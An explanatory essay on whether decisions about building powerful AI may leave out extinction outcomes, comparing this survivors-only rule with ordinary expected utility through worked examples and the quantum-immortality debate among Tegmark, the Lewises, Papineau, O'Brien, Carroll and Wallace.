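# Should decisions about building powerful AI ignore outcomes that no one survives?

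## The rule of leaving out outcomes that no one survives

The survivors-only rule is a proposal about how to choose when one of the options might kill everyone. Someone who follows it ignores every outcome in which no observer remains alive and compares the options by the remaining outcomes. An observer here is a being that has experiences and can notice its situation. Humans are observers, but whether an AI system could be one is in dispute. A future that contains nothing but machines stays in the comparison only if those machines are observers.

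Some people base the rule on quantum physics. They hold that every possible result of an event happens somewhere, so somebody always lives to see a good one. Others base it on ethics and hold that extinction leaves nobody for whom things have gone badly. Critics of both arguments answer that the people who make the choice are alive when they make it, and can care about an outcome that nobody will see.

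The question arises for AI because some of the people who work on it think it could kill everyone. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has gathered estimates from many more people. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the survey by the Hungarian news site Portfolio, researchers who answered in December 2024 gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and the researchers who ran the survey doubt how accurate even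 experts can be about a danger without precedent. Still, a 10% chance of extinction would weigh heavily against a project in an ordinary calculation, but would not count at all under the survivors-only rule.

The rule excludes only extinction, while figures like these also cover outcomes with survivors. People who live on without power are still observers, so that part of the AI Impacts figure stays in the calculation in full. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave it a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would meet that description but leave billions of observers, so the rule would not exclude it.

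### The formula

The usual way to compare acts under uncertainty is by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own values. To get the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and add up the products. With A for the act and U for utility:

E[U | A] = sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome | A) × U(outcome)

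Let S stand for "at least one observer survives". The survivors-only rule scores the act by a different quantity:

E[U | A, S] = (sum, over outcomes with survivors, of P(outcome | A) × U(outcome)) ÷ P(S | A)

Dividing by P(S | A) at the end is the rescaling. After the outcomes without survivors are removed, the remaining probabilities add up to less than one, and the division makes them add up to one again.

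The chance of survival therefore has no effect of its own on the score. An act that leaves humanity a one-in-a-million chance of survival scores as high as a safe act if the survivors fare equally well. An act that is certain to kill everyone gets no score, because the formula would require dividing by zero.

### Dropping, zero and loss

Suppose a safe act guarantees survival worth 100, while a risky act has a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of survival worth 101. How the two acts compare can depend heavily on how the chooser treats extinction.

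| Treatment of extinction | Safe act | Risky act | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it and rescale | 100 | 101 | Risky |
| Count it at zero | 100 | 10.1 | Safe |
| Count it as a loss of 100 | 100 | −79.9 | Safe |

Under dropping, the risky act has one remaining outcome, worth 101, and its probability is rescaled to one, so the act's expected value is 101. Under zero, the outcome that no one survives counts as 0, so the expected value is 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 0 = 10.1. Under loss, that outcome counts as −100, so the expected value is 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × (−100) = −79.9.

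A person who says that extinction "doesn't count" might mean that it should be dropped from the calculation or that it has a value of zero. Dropping it leaves the value of the risky act at 101, but including a 90% chance of a zero outcome lowers that value to 10.1. So someone who thinks extinction is neither good nor bad has no reason yet to take the risky act.

Valuing extinction at zero and counting it as a loss can lead to different preferences when survival itself could be bad. If a future of general misery has a value of −20, someone who values extinction at zero prefers extinction to that future, while someone who values extinction at −100 prefers the misery. The two valuations agree in the example above because both survival outcomes are good.

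Neither chooser rules out every gamble with extinction. If the risky act's survivors had a future worth 2,000 instead of 101, the act would score 200 with extinction valued at zero and 110 with extinction valued at −100, beating the safe act in both cases. Both choosers require a gain large enough to outweigh the danger, whereas under the survivors-only rule one extra point is enough, however great the danger.

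### What dropping amounts to

A little algebra shows what value the rule implicitly puts on extinction. For a given act, call the chance that someone survives p, the average utility of the surviving outcomes m, and the utility of extinction x. Ordinary expected utility is then

p × m + (1 − p) × x

and the survivors-only score is simply m. Set the two equal and subtract p × m from both sides. What remains is (1 − p) × x = (1 − p) × m, so that x = m whenever there is any chance of extinction at all. To drop extinction is therefore the same as to count it and to value it at the average of that act's surviving outcomes.

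In the example, this gives everyone's death a value of 101, one point more than the safe future. An ordinary expected-utility chooser who valued extinction at x would take the risky act only if 10.1 + 0.9x were more than 100, so x would have to exceed about 99.9. They would have to believe that extinction is very nearly as good as safe survival, which few people who find the rule attractive would say explicitly.

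The implied value of extinction also varies between acts. If another act has the same 90% chance of the same extinction and a 10% chance of survival worth 5, the implied value of extinction for that act is 5. Expected utility theory gives an outcome one value, whichever act leads to it, so the rule is a different way of deciding, not just an unusual opinion about how bad extinction is.

Leaving out an outcome only when no observer survives also has odd effects. Suppose the risky act's bad outcome instead leaves a handful of people alive in a ruined world, and that outcome is valued at −100. Because those people are observers, the outcome is counted and the act scores −79.9. If they die too, the outcome is left out and the score returns to 101.

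For many decisions, though, leaving out extinction is harmless. *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin's essay on survival and AI risk, describes an investor who is considering a long-term stake in an AI-heavy company and will gain from it only if humanity survives. This investor can sensibly compare shares by how they would do in futures with survivors. The purchase does not noticeably change the chance of extinction, so p and x are the same for every share, and ranking the shares by p × m + (1 − p) × x gives the same order as ranking them by m. The two methods can rank options differently only when the act itself changes the chance that anyone survives. A decision about whether to build a dangerous AI system does change that chance, so the investor's example does not justify leaving out extinction there.

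An outcome can matter to a decision even if the person deciding will not be there to receive it, according to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), a paper on probability in quantum theory. Its example is a person whose decision will affect the happiness of a group of children, and who cares only about their total happiness. Whether this person will be alive to see the result makes no difference to the calculation, and neither does whether they will live on as one of the children. The calculation uses the values the person holds when deciding. On this view, the fact that money is no use to a dead investor does not show that every outcome lacks utility unless someone is there to receive it.

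That answer covers the death of the person choosing, but extinction would kill the children as well. The paper's example does not settle what an empty world is worth. It does refute one simple argument for the rule, that a decision must leave out an outcome because the person deciding will not be alive for it.

### Anthropic reasoning

Part of the rule's appeal comes from anthropic reasoning, a sound method in a neighbouring field that takes into account that evidence is found only where someone exists to collect it. In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg says an observation selection effect occurs when some property of a thing is correlated with the observer being there.

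His everyday examples involve no catastrophe. A shopper who keeps choosing at random between two queues, one twice as slow as the other, will spend two thirds of their waiting time in the slow one and will feel unlucky without being so. In the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald looked at bombers that had come home with bullet holes and advised the military to put armour where there were no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come home.

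Wald's advice is a useful check on the survivors-only rule. He noticed that his sample contained only planes that had returned, and he corrected for the lost ones. An air force following the survivors-only rule would instead judge each design only by the planes that returned. Anthropic reasoning concerns what to believe, given that one exists, so a further argument is needed to get from it to the rule, which concerns what to choose. Philosophers also disagree about anthropic reasoning itself. They are divided mainly between the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, two rival accounts of what one's own existence is evidence for.

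### Many worlds and branch weight

The argument from physics also relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, which the physicist Hugh Everett first proposed in 1957. A quantum measurement can have several possible results, and quantum theory gives a probability for each. On this interpretation, all of them occur, each in its own branch of reality, and the branches then develop separately. The person who made the measurement also divides and has a successor in each branch.

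Quantum theory assigns each branch a number called its amplitude, and the squared size of the amplitude is the branch's weight, or measure. Amplitudes of about 0.95 and 0.32, for instance, give weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Weight plays the role that probability plays elsewhere. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) illustrates this with Alice, who is offered a bet with an expected value of $5 on a measurement with two equally weighted results. Alice knows that both results will occur, so she is really choosing how to divide goods among her successors. The paper advises her to care about each successor in proportion to the weight of that successor's branch. The expected-utility formula then stays the same, with weights in place of probabilities.

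Nobody dies in Alice's bet, but suppose a quantum event determines the outcome of the risky act from the example. Everyone dies in a branch with weight 0.9, and there are survivors in a branch with weight 0.1. Anyone who looks around afterwards is in the surviving branch, so the probability of being there, given that someone is looking, is one. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (2009) accepts this but points out that the surviving branch's weight has not grown. A split divides the existing weight among the branches, and deaths in one branch do not transfer its weight to another, so the surviving branch still has weight 0.1.

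The step from 0.1 to one is the same division by P(S | A) that appears in the survivors-only formula. The step is correct for a survivor who wants to know which branch they are in. It needs a defence when someone uses it beforehand to decide whether to bring the event about. Believers in quantum immortality, the claim that a person should always expect to find themselves alive, believe they have one. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* distinguishes the prospective question of whether a person should expect to survive a deadly quantum experiment from the retrospective question of whether someone who has survived it can count that as evidence for many worlds. A decision about AI depends on the prospective question. In a single world, 0.1 is the chance that anyone survives, but if many worlds is true and the outcome depends on quantum chance, survivors are certain to exist, in a branch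 of weight 0.1.

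## The argument from quantum branching

Believers in quantum immortality expect to experience survival even when they know that the surviving branch has a weight of only 0.1, because the other branch contains none of their experiences. The physicist Euan Squires made this point in a book first published in 1986, and Mark William O'Brien summarises his argument in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. In the summary, someone plays a deadly game whose result depends on a quantum measurement. Nobody can observe their own instant death, so the player can only observe survival. From the player's point of view, survival therefore has a probability of one.

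In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) writes that Hugh Everett was probably the first to see that constant branching implies a kind of immortality, though Everett never said so in public.

### The thought experiment

The physicist Max Tegmark worked the idea out in more detail in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997). He wanted an experiment that could distinguish many worlds from its rivals. On some rival interpretations, a measurement "collapses" the quantum state, so only one result occurs.

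He imagines a device that measures a particle and can get either of two equally weighted results. One result makes the device immediately kill the person beside it, and the other makes it only click.

As long as the device threatens nobody, the interpretations make the same prediction, that a person who watches ten measurements will see an irregular series of the two results. On many worlds, the ten measurements produce 2^10 = 1,024 branches of equal weight, and the observer in each branch remembers a different series. Most of these series look random, so the results look like chance to most observers. Tegmark calls the world as perceived by someone in it the inside view. The outside view is a mathematician's, and it contains a single quantum state that evolves deterministically.

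The predictions differ once the observer's own life depends on the result. If measurements collapse the state, she is either alive or dead after the first one. She should expect to hear a click or two at best, and then nothing. If many worlds is true, the first measurement leaves a state with two parts:

(1/√2) × (harmless result, observer alive) + (1/√2) × (deadly result, observer dead)

Each part has a weight of 1/2, but only the first contains anyone who perceives anything. Tegmark argues that exactly one observer has perceptions both before and after the measurement. The device acts too fast for her to notice a change, so she is certain to hear a click. The same reasoning applies to every later measurement, so after ten she will have heard ten clicks.

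Tegmark can say this without changing the usual quantum probabilities because he applies them at the moment when a person becomes aware of the result. Supporters of the main interpretations use the same method to predict what a person will perceive. They let the quantum state develop, then convert weights into probabilities at that moment. In the deadly branch the person never becomes aware of the result, so Tegmark concludes that the method does not apply there.

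He also borrows an example that shows how probability can enter a world where every result occurs. An observer sleeps through a measurement, and an assistant puts her bed in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. When she wakes, she can assign a 50% probability to being in the first room, because she does not know where she is. But if the second result kills her in her sleep, nobody wakes in the second room to wonder where they are.

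The survivor could also reject collapse with about 99.9% confidence, because ten clicks in a row have a chance of 1 in 1,024 if measurements collapse the state. She could not persuade anyone else, though, because an assistant standing by would see her die in branches with a total weight of 1,023/1,024. Tegmark offered the experiment as a test of a physical theory and drew no general lesson about which risks to take. He has since withdrawn the conclusion and now thinks the person in the experiment should expect only the ordinary chance of survival.

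### Tegmark's three conditions

Bruce (2004), in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, quotes three conditions that Tegmark thinks the experiment has to meet:

1. The random event must be a quantum event, so that the person really enters a combined state of dead and alive.
2. It must kill the person, or at least make them unconscious, before they can become aware of the result.
3. It must be virtually certain to kill and not just to injure.

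The first condition matters because, if the result was already fixed when the experiment began, there may be no other branch in which the person survives. Bruce does not fully accept this condition, because chaotic processes very quickly magnify the differences between quantum outcomes. An event that looks classical might therefore turn out differently in different branches.

Tegmark stated only the second condition outright in 1997, when he put the timescale of human perception at about a hundredth of a second. If death took longer, the person in the deadly branch would know for a moment that they were about to die, and the claim that only the survivor experiences anything would be false.

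The third condition matters because a person can survive with an injury. Suppose a person is unharmed in a branch with weight 0.5, dies in one with weight 0.4, and survives with a serious injury in one with weight 0.1. If they leave out the branch where they die and rescale the other weights, their chance of injury is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or one in six. Their chance of coming through ten such rounds unharmed is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, so even someone certain of survival should expect an injury.

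Tegmark says that most accidents and common causes of death do not meet all three conditions. People usually die gradually, passing through states of fading consciousness, each of which they can experience.

O'Brien sets a stricter condition on timing, confining his argument to cases in which the person dies with no delay after the branches separate. If there is even a slight delay, someone is briefly alive in the doomed branch and does not know which branch they are in. They could then assign an ordinary probability to being the one who will die. His example of a case without delay is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a region of space drops to a lower energy state. The change spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches, so no warning can arrive ahead of it.

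Even this example depends on how branching works. Suppose the decay began five billion light-years away and is about to reach Earth. If the whole universe branches at once, people here have been in a doomed branch for a very long time without knowing it. If branching spreads no faster than light, the split reaches them at the same moment as the destruction, so they have no time to be unsure which branch they are in. O'Brien assumes that branching is local. He reports that Sean Carroll, a physicist who supports many worlds, thinks there is no fact about which description is right.

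### From expecting survival to ignoring the risk

Getting from Tegmark's experiment to the survivors-only rule requires a step from what a person should expect to what they should do. Peter Lewis (2000), in *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?*, considered the question from the position of the cat in Erwin Schrödinger's example, which shares a closed box with a mechanism that kills it if an atom decays. He discussed "many minds", a close relative of many worlds, and argued that a person who joined the cat would have only one successor with any experiences, and that this successor would be unharmed.

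The philosopher David Papineau, who rejects the argument, calls this a "death-defying implication" because it seems to mean that people may risk death freely. He adds that it is unclear whether such an implication would count against the theory. He also reports that the philosopher David Lewis reached a similar conclusion in a lecture in Canberra in June 2001. In Papineau's summary, Lewis held that under a theory without collapse, people should never expect death and so need not take risks of death into account when they decide, which is the survivors-only rule for a single person.

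David Lewis died later that year, and the lecture came out in 2004 as "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?". The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* sets out his reasoning. He asks what the cat should expect to experience. The answer cannot be "either life or death", he says, because there is no such thing as the experience of being dead. The cat should therefore ignore the branches in which it dies and base its expectations on the others. Since it is alive in all of those, it should be confident that it will survive.

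Lewis had believed something like this since about 1960. He got the idea from a story rather than from physics. In the story, a company claimed to sell travel by matter-transmitter, but really made a duplicate of each customer at the destination and killed the original. Lewis thought this was not very wicked, as long as the killing involved no unpleasantness. He would expect to have the experiences of the traveller who arrived, because the original would not have any. He wrote to Peter Lewis in April 2001 that "one surviving branch is good enough."

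Lewis himself pointed out an unpleasant consequence of this view. Quantum chance plays a part in every cause of death, so a person always survives in some branch. They should then expect to live forever. But the argument guarantees only that they stay alive, and most ways of surviving a deadly illness or accident leave a person badly damaged. Lenart (2019), in *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, summarises the fate Lewis feared as crippled, lonely, mentally infirm and deathly ill, though never dead.

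The survivors-only formula gives the same result. Suppose an illness kills the patient in branches with weight 0.99, leaves them alive but ruined in branches with weight 0.009, and ends in full recovery in branches with weight 0.001. After rescaling the weights to count only survivors, the patient faces a 90% chance of ruin and a 10% chance of recovery. If ruin is worth −50 and recovery 100, the illness scores −35. A person who follows the rule would go to great lengths to avoid it, even though they give no weight to dying. So the rule makes people careless only about dangers that kill without leaving ruined survivors.

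Turchin reports that the philosopher István Aranyosi accepts Lewis's premises but reaches a more comforting conclusion. Aranyosi holds that the relevant split comes before a person loses consciousness, not just before they die, so people should mostly expect to avoid serious accidents. He adds that a badly damaged brain is less able to suffer and to remember suffering. Turchin answers that some terrible conditions, such as whole-body paralysis and locked-in syndrome, leave consciousness intact.

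For this reason, Turchin calls quantum immortality one of the strongest arguments against suicide, not an argument for it. If the idea is true, he writes, an attempt would probably end in serious injury, permanent brain damage and endless suffering. If the idea is false, it offers no protection from death.

Peter Lewis is a critic of the many-worlds theory, and David Lewis rejected it, mainly because he thought it could not make sense of probability. *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (Papineau, 2004) disputes that charge. Both Lewises claimed that anyone who does believe in many worlds ought to expect to survive. Several of the theory's best-known supporters, including Papineau, Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace, disagree, saying that branches in which the person dies count like any others.

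### What will happen, and where will I find myself?

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (latest version October 2025, accepted by the philosophy journal *Synthese*), O'Brien tries to show that these supporters cannot dismiss the argument as a mistake. He thinks the two sides are answering different questions, because "What should I expect?" can mean two things.

It can mean "What should I expect to happen?", which O'Brien calls the objective question, or "In which futures should I expect to find myself?", which he calls the subjective question. If the deadly branch again has a weight of 0.9, the answer to the objective question is that the person will probably die. The answer to the subjective question is that they will find themselves alive, because they have no successor in the deadly branch. O'Brien sees no conflict between these answers. Both are consistent with the weights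 that quantum theory assigns, and the second is conditional on the person having a successor.

That condition is why he discards the deadly branches instead of giving them a utility of zero. He compares the question to a prospective parent asking what sort of home they could provide if they had a child. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a child, and the household would then have an income of $50,000. The child would grow up in a household with $50,000. Counting the childless futures as zero would give an average of $15,000, but that answers a different question, since no child would live on that amount. Similarly, assigning zero to a deadly branch would treat an absent person as a present one whose experience is neutral.

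This explains why the subjective question is sensible. O'Brien treats whether anyone should base their choices on the answer as a separate question of values. The principle he defends is also narrower than the survivors-only rule. He says that people should consider only their living successors when they assess utility that comes from their own experience. He sets aside anything a person might care about without experiencing it, especially the grief of those they leave behind. Someone who wants to survive for her family's sake may be more interested in the objective question.

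An example from Turchin shows why that restriction matters. An ordinary lottery with a 10% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $100. In a second lottery, with the same odds and prize, the player survives only by winning. A player who cares only about what they will feel can ignore the worlds where they feel nothing, and so will value this lottery at $1,000. Turchin then supposes that the player is a mother who needs the money to pay for her child's treatment. If she plays, in nine tenths of the worlds her child has neither the treatment nor a mother. He calls values like hers "world-caring" and thinks most evolved human values are of this kind.

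The argument from branching supports the survivors-only rule at most for the part of a person's utility that consists of their own experiences. A premise about what a parent, or an official deciding for the public, will feel cannot justify the whole rule, because their decisions also concern what happens to other people.

Within those limits, O'Brien defends the argument against formal attack. David Wallace and the physicist David Deutsch have derived the usual quantum probabilities from principles of rational choice. O'Brien replies that their derivation shows how to weigh a given set of possible rewards, so it doesn't settle whether oblivion belongs in that set when someone considers only their own experience. A critic could add a principle that requires people to value every branch, but O'Brien thinks this would be arbitrary, especially for those who like many worlds because it assumes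 so little.

He does not claim to have proved that people should expect survival. He thinks there is no fact about who is right if his opponents will neither add such a principle nor accept a theory of personal identity that most of them dislike. He leans towards quantum immortality on psychological grounds, which he illustrates with a story about deadly fusion reactors.

### Which successor is the same person?

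The survivor's experiences are a comfort to the person who enters the experiment only if the survivor is that person in the way that matters. Branching makes it hard to say whether this is so. If someone splits in two and both successors are strictly identical to the original, they must be identical to each other, yet they go on to lead separate lives. O'Brien considers three ways to resolve this problem.

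Derek Parfit held that there is no further fact about identity once we know all the physical and psychological facts. He thought that what matters is psychological continuity, which both successors have equally. Theodore Sider holds a similar view, in which "I" refers to a brief stage of a person, and that stage has a special relation to each of its successors that they do not have to each other. David Lewis held that there were two people all along. They were exactly alike until the split, and each was already headed for a different result without knowing which.

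On the first two views, a deadly measurement leaves the person with one successor instead of two. Their psychological life continues without a break, and O'Brien describes the event as a failure to split. No one who existed before the measurement misses out on the surviving branch, because there was no second person to miss out.

David Lewis's theory of identity gives a different answer, because it implies that two people enter the experiment. One of them will die, and each can wonder beforehand whether they are that one. A 50% probability of death then expresses real ignorance, as it does for a passenger who does not know which of two trains will crash. His theory therefore offers the most help to those who reject his own conclusion about the cat. However, Peter Lewis has argued that even on this theory there is no real uncertainty before the measurement.

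O'Brien thinks that most of his opponents cannot use it anyway, because something would have to make one of the two people *me* although they are alike in every quality, and no observation could detect what it was. Carroll, for example, says that continuity of experience is what matters to being a person, and rejects any "mystical essence". O'Brien's argument is aimed at people like Carroll, who want a physical theory with very few assumptions. It has no force against someone who accepts Lewis's view of identity or does not believe in many worlds.

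The same issue determines what a survivor can learn from having survived. After an ordinary measurement, I learn something from being the observer who saw a particular result, because I could have been the one who saw the other. On Parfit's view, there is nobody else I could have been after a deadly measurement, so I learn only that there is a survivor. O'Brien concludes that survival against long odds can be evidence for many worlds, because someone is certain to survive if many worlds is true. He compares this with a common explanation of why the constants of physics permit life, which is that there are many universes and observers can arise only in the suitable ones. In his view, anyone who rejects the first inference must also reject the second, which many supporters of many worlds are reluctant to do.

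### An infinite universe

Turchin argues that a person could have copies without branching, and even without quantum mechanics, if the universe is large enough. A human brain has about 5 × 10^26 atoms and can be in only a finite number of states. If space is infinite and contains enough variety, every one of these states will occur again somewhere. Turchin cites an estimate by Tegmark that a person's nearest exact copy is about 10^(10^29) metres away.

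The argument needs a copy who shares the person's life up to the point of death and then escapes, because a copy whose life was the same in every detail would die at the same moment. Turchin imagines a pilot whose spacecraft is falling into the Sun. In a varied enough universe, some copy of the pilot meets a passing alien ship, or wakes up and finds that the fall was a dream.

He states the general claim in terms of "observer-moments", the shortest periods of experience. O(I, t) is the experience of person I at time t. A person is immortal if, for every O(I, t), at least one O(I, t+1) exists, so that no moment of experience is the last. The next moment exists in another branch if many worlds is true, or in a distant place if the universe is infinite.

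Turchin names two requirements for this to work. The universe must really contain the copies, and a person must be right to treat the survival of a copy as their own. How the two combine depends on what makes someone the same person over time:

| What makes someone the same person | Many worlds | Infinite universe without branching | Only the visible universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the same information in the mind | Survives | Does not die out | Dies |
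| An unbroken causal link to the earlier self | Survives | Dies | Dies |
| Nothing, since all conscious beings are one | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The middle row shows the drawback of the infinite-universe version. This version does not need many worlds, and Turchin considers an infinite universe better supported by present cosmology. But a distant copy has no causal connection with the person who entered the experiment, whereas a survivor in another branch developed from that person. Even the duplicate in Lewis's travel company example was made from the original. A person can take comfort in a distant copy only if they believe that matching information is enough without a causal connection.

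Turchin is unsure whether all this is true. He suggests a credence of about 50%, though he admits that any figure is arbitrary, and he uses it in decisions such as whether to choose cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope of later revival. Suppose a person has a one-in-a-million chance of living naturally to the year 2100, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching it through cryonics. Cryonics then accounts for about 99.9% of the futures in which they are alive in 2100. If some version of them is sure to be alive then, they should expect cryonics to have worked. Turchin multiplies the 99.9% by his 50% credence, which raises the chance of success from 0.1% to about 50%. This is the survivors-only rescaling, discounted for the possibility that the whole idea is wrong.

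He also describes this form of immortality as a last line of defence against a catastrophe that destroys humanity. A copy of each person would survive in a branch or region that the catastrophe had spared. But everyone on the Earth it struck would still be dead, and the share of worlds with a living humanity would not increase.

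## The reply that every branch counts

Papineau, Carroll and Wallace believe in many worlds, but think that a person deciding what to do should give full weight to the branches in which she is dead. On their view, if she will be dead in half of her future by weight, she should treat the experiment as she would an even chance of death in a single world. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien calls people who hold this view mortalists and those who expect to survive immortalists.

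Carroll gives a reason for counting branches by weight in Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This One?*, an extract from his book *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019). He imagines a machine that does nothing but make quantum measurements, each of which splits the world in two. If both copies counted in full, one measurement would turn a world with a total well-being of 100 into two worlds with a total of 200. Whoever switched the machine on would do more good than anyone in history, though nobody's life would have changed. Carroll avoids this result by multiplying the well-being in each branch by the branch's weight, which gives a total of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100. He points out that physicists have to treat energy in the same way, or it would not be conserved. If everyone dies in one of the two branches, the same method gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so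 half of the well-being is lost.

### Papineau's secret garden

Peter Lewis thought that a believer in many minds should join Schrödinger's cat in its box for an hour, despite a 50% chance of death, if refusing carried a significant risk of an unpleasant but nonlethal punishment. Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), traces this advice to the premise that a person should weigh good and bad results only as they affect her successors. He compares it with the premise that she should weigh these results whether or not she has a successor to experience them.

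Suppose that coming out unharmed is worth 100, death is worth 0, and staying outside is worth 80 after allowing for the punishment. If only successors count, getting in is worth 100, so she should get in. If every branch counts, getting in is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so she should stay out.

Someone might accept the successors-only premise because they think only experiences have value. Papineau replies that he could sensibly want his secret garden to flourish after his death, even if no conscious being will ever enjoy it. He adds that the premise does not follow even if only experiences matter. Expected utility depends on how outcomes compare, so adding 50 to the value of every outcome would not change any choice. If a future is valuable because it contains a person's experiences, a future without them is worse, wherever zero is set on the scale.

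O'Brien accepts the point about the garden, so he limits his premise to utility that comes from personal experience. But a person's wish to go on living may be like Papineau's wish for his garden. Someone can want now to be alive next year, not just want any experiences she has then to be pleasant. O'Brien's premise doesn't cover that wish, so someone who has it still has a reason to stay out of the box.

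Papineau also prefers the every-branch premise because it gives the same advice as ordinary thinking. He suggests that people's inclinations about risk evolved because they served their ancestors' interests, so a theory is less plausible if it implies that very different inclinations would have served those interests much better. O'Brien agrees that the every-branch premise is closer to ordinary thinking, but sees little advantage in that. He finds it surprising that, if many worlds is true, such a large change in our picture of reality should make so little difference to our decisions.

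### The survivor's certainty

Peter Lewis also argued from probability. He rescaled the probabilities to cover only the outcomes in which the person has a successor, so that, before she climbs into the box, she should be certain that she will survive.

Papineau calls this "premature renormalization". He thinks a person's degrees of belief should match the objective probabilities in the branch she occupies when she decides. Before the hour begins, survival has a probability of 0.5 in that branch. An hour later, her successor is in a narrower branch where survival has already happened, and rightly gives it a probability of one. Papineau sees no reason for her to adopt that probability before she gets in.

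After an ordinary measurement, one successor is certain of having seen "up" and another is equally certain of having seen "down". The person about to measure cannot adopt both certainties, so she uses the weights. If "down" kills her, she can adopt the one remaining certainty without contradicting herself, but each result still has a weight of 0.5.

O'Brien replies that the many-worlds theory contains no objective probabilities for a person's beliefs to match, because every result occurs. It contains only weights, and the two sides disagree about how people should turn weights into expectations. David Lewis's theory of identity could supply objective probabilities, but most mortalists reject it. In his 2004 reply to Lewis, Papineau also complained that immortalists change the rule linking expectations to weights without giving a reason. O'Brien denies that they change it, because he thinks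 the rule answers only the objective question.

The reply weakens Papineau's appeal to objective probability, but his argument does not depend on it. Immortalists already follow weights when nobody's life is at stake, so they still have to explain why a deadly result is an exception. Papineau does not claim to have a deeper justification for following weights, but he notes that philosophers have none for following chances in a single world either.

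### Branches with nobody in them

Papineau allows one case where a person would have no reason to stay out of the box. The mathematics of quantum theory permits many ways of dividing the world into parts, and most of them correspond to nothing a human would recognise. One motive for the "many minds" view is the idea that conscious minds pick out the recognisable branches. If so, a future without minds would not be a branch, so there would be nothing to weigh against survival.

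If one person died, other people's minds could still pick out the branch where it happened, but nothing could pick out a branch in which every conscious being had died. Papineau remarks that it would not be very reassuring if the theory gave people reason to stay out of the box but implied no danger in acts that would probably destroy all sentient life. On this version of the theory, the survivors-only rule would follow from the physics without any premise about what people should value.

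Papineau does not think believers in many worlds have to accept this version. Most of them say that physical processes form branches, whether or not anyone is conscious of the result. Peter Lewis cannot rely on this version either, because he meant his argument to apply to theories in which minds play no part in forming branches. If lifeless branches exist, a person who gets into the box creates one in which she is dead, which gives her a reason to stay out.

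### Carroll on death and compensation

Carroll asks his readers to imagine that they live in a single world and that someone shoots them from behind, killing them instantly. He asks whether they would object to this, leaving aside other people's feelings. Most people would, even though they could not be upset about it once dead. Carroll thinks their objection is reasonable because they are alive now and care how long they will live. He thinks a believer in many worlds can just as reasonably want a long and happy life for all her future selves.

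He also argues that one successor's gain does not compensate another for a loss. In his example, a philanthropist offers a physicist a million dollars if an electron's spin is up, in return for one dollar if it is down. The two results have equal weight, so the bet has an expected value of $499,999.50 and she should take it. But if the philanthropist arrives after she has seen "down", she has no reason to pay a dollar just because someone in another branch is getting a million. Carroll compares her two successors to identical twins, who came from a single cell but are separate people.

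Still, Carroll allows the physicist to weigh one successor's loss against another's gain before the measurement, so his objection does not rule out every gamble with her successors' lives, though it supports giving each of them full weight. The objection is also harder to apply to an instant death than to a lost dollar or a slower death, because a successor who dies instantly is left with no point of view from which to regret the bargain.

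O'Brien answers Carroll with his story about fusion reactors. In the story, set sixty years from now, humanity gets almost all its energy from a new kind of reactor, in use for more than twenty years. Physicists find that a new theory they have come to accept implies the reactors should cause vacuum decay and destroy everyone within five minutes. After much debate, they conclude that the many-worlds interpretation is true and that the reactors have been destroying people constantly, leaving survivors only in rare branches.

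At first, the mortalists in the story are extremely upset and agree that the reactors must stop. But an immediate shutdown would bring famine and war, and few people can stay terrified for decades in a world that seems safe. Many mortalists become resigned to the reactors, and a new generation grows up believing that people should expect to survive. O'Brien takes this as a sign that immortalism fits better with what people care about once they have had time to adjust.

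But the mortalists' loss of fear does not show that they were wrong to want the reactors stopped, because people can get used to a danger without changing their judgement of it. O'Brien says that immortalism wins in the story for economic, social and psychological reasons, not because it has a better argument. He also admits that the converts are a small minority, because most of the people's successors are dead and have no preferences at all. Consulting only the survivors therefore introduces survivorship bias. O'Brien answers that if there is no objective truth about which attitude is right, it is reasonable to choose the one that people could live with.

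### Wallace's single-world test

In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), as O'Brien reports, Wallace argues that if people should expect to survive simply because nobody can experience oblivion, then even in a single world nobody should expect to die, which is absurd. Papineau makes a similar point about the view that only experiences matter. Someone who held that view in a single world could get into the box, reasoning that one result would be fine and the other wouldn't matter.

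O'Brien replies that the immortalist's argument also relies on a guaranteed successor. Many worlds provides one, but in a single world the person's experience may end.

This answers Wallace's argument as O'Brien reports it, but it relies heavily on the guarantee of a successor. A surviving branch guarantees one whether its weight is 0.5 or one in a million. If her life would be equally good in both cases, an immortalist who cares only about her own experiences has no reason to prefer the larger weight. The reply also fails if no branch contains a survivor, because her experience then ends just as it would in a single world.

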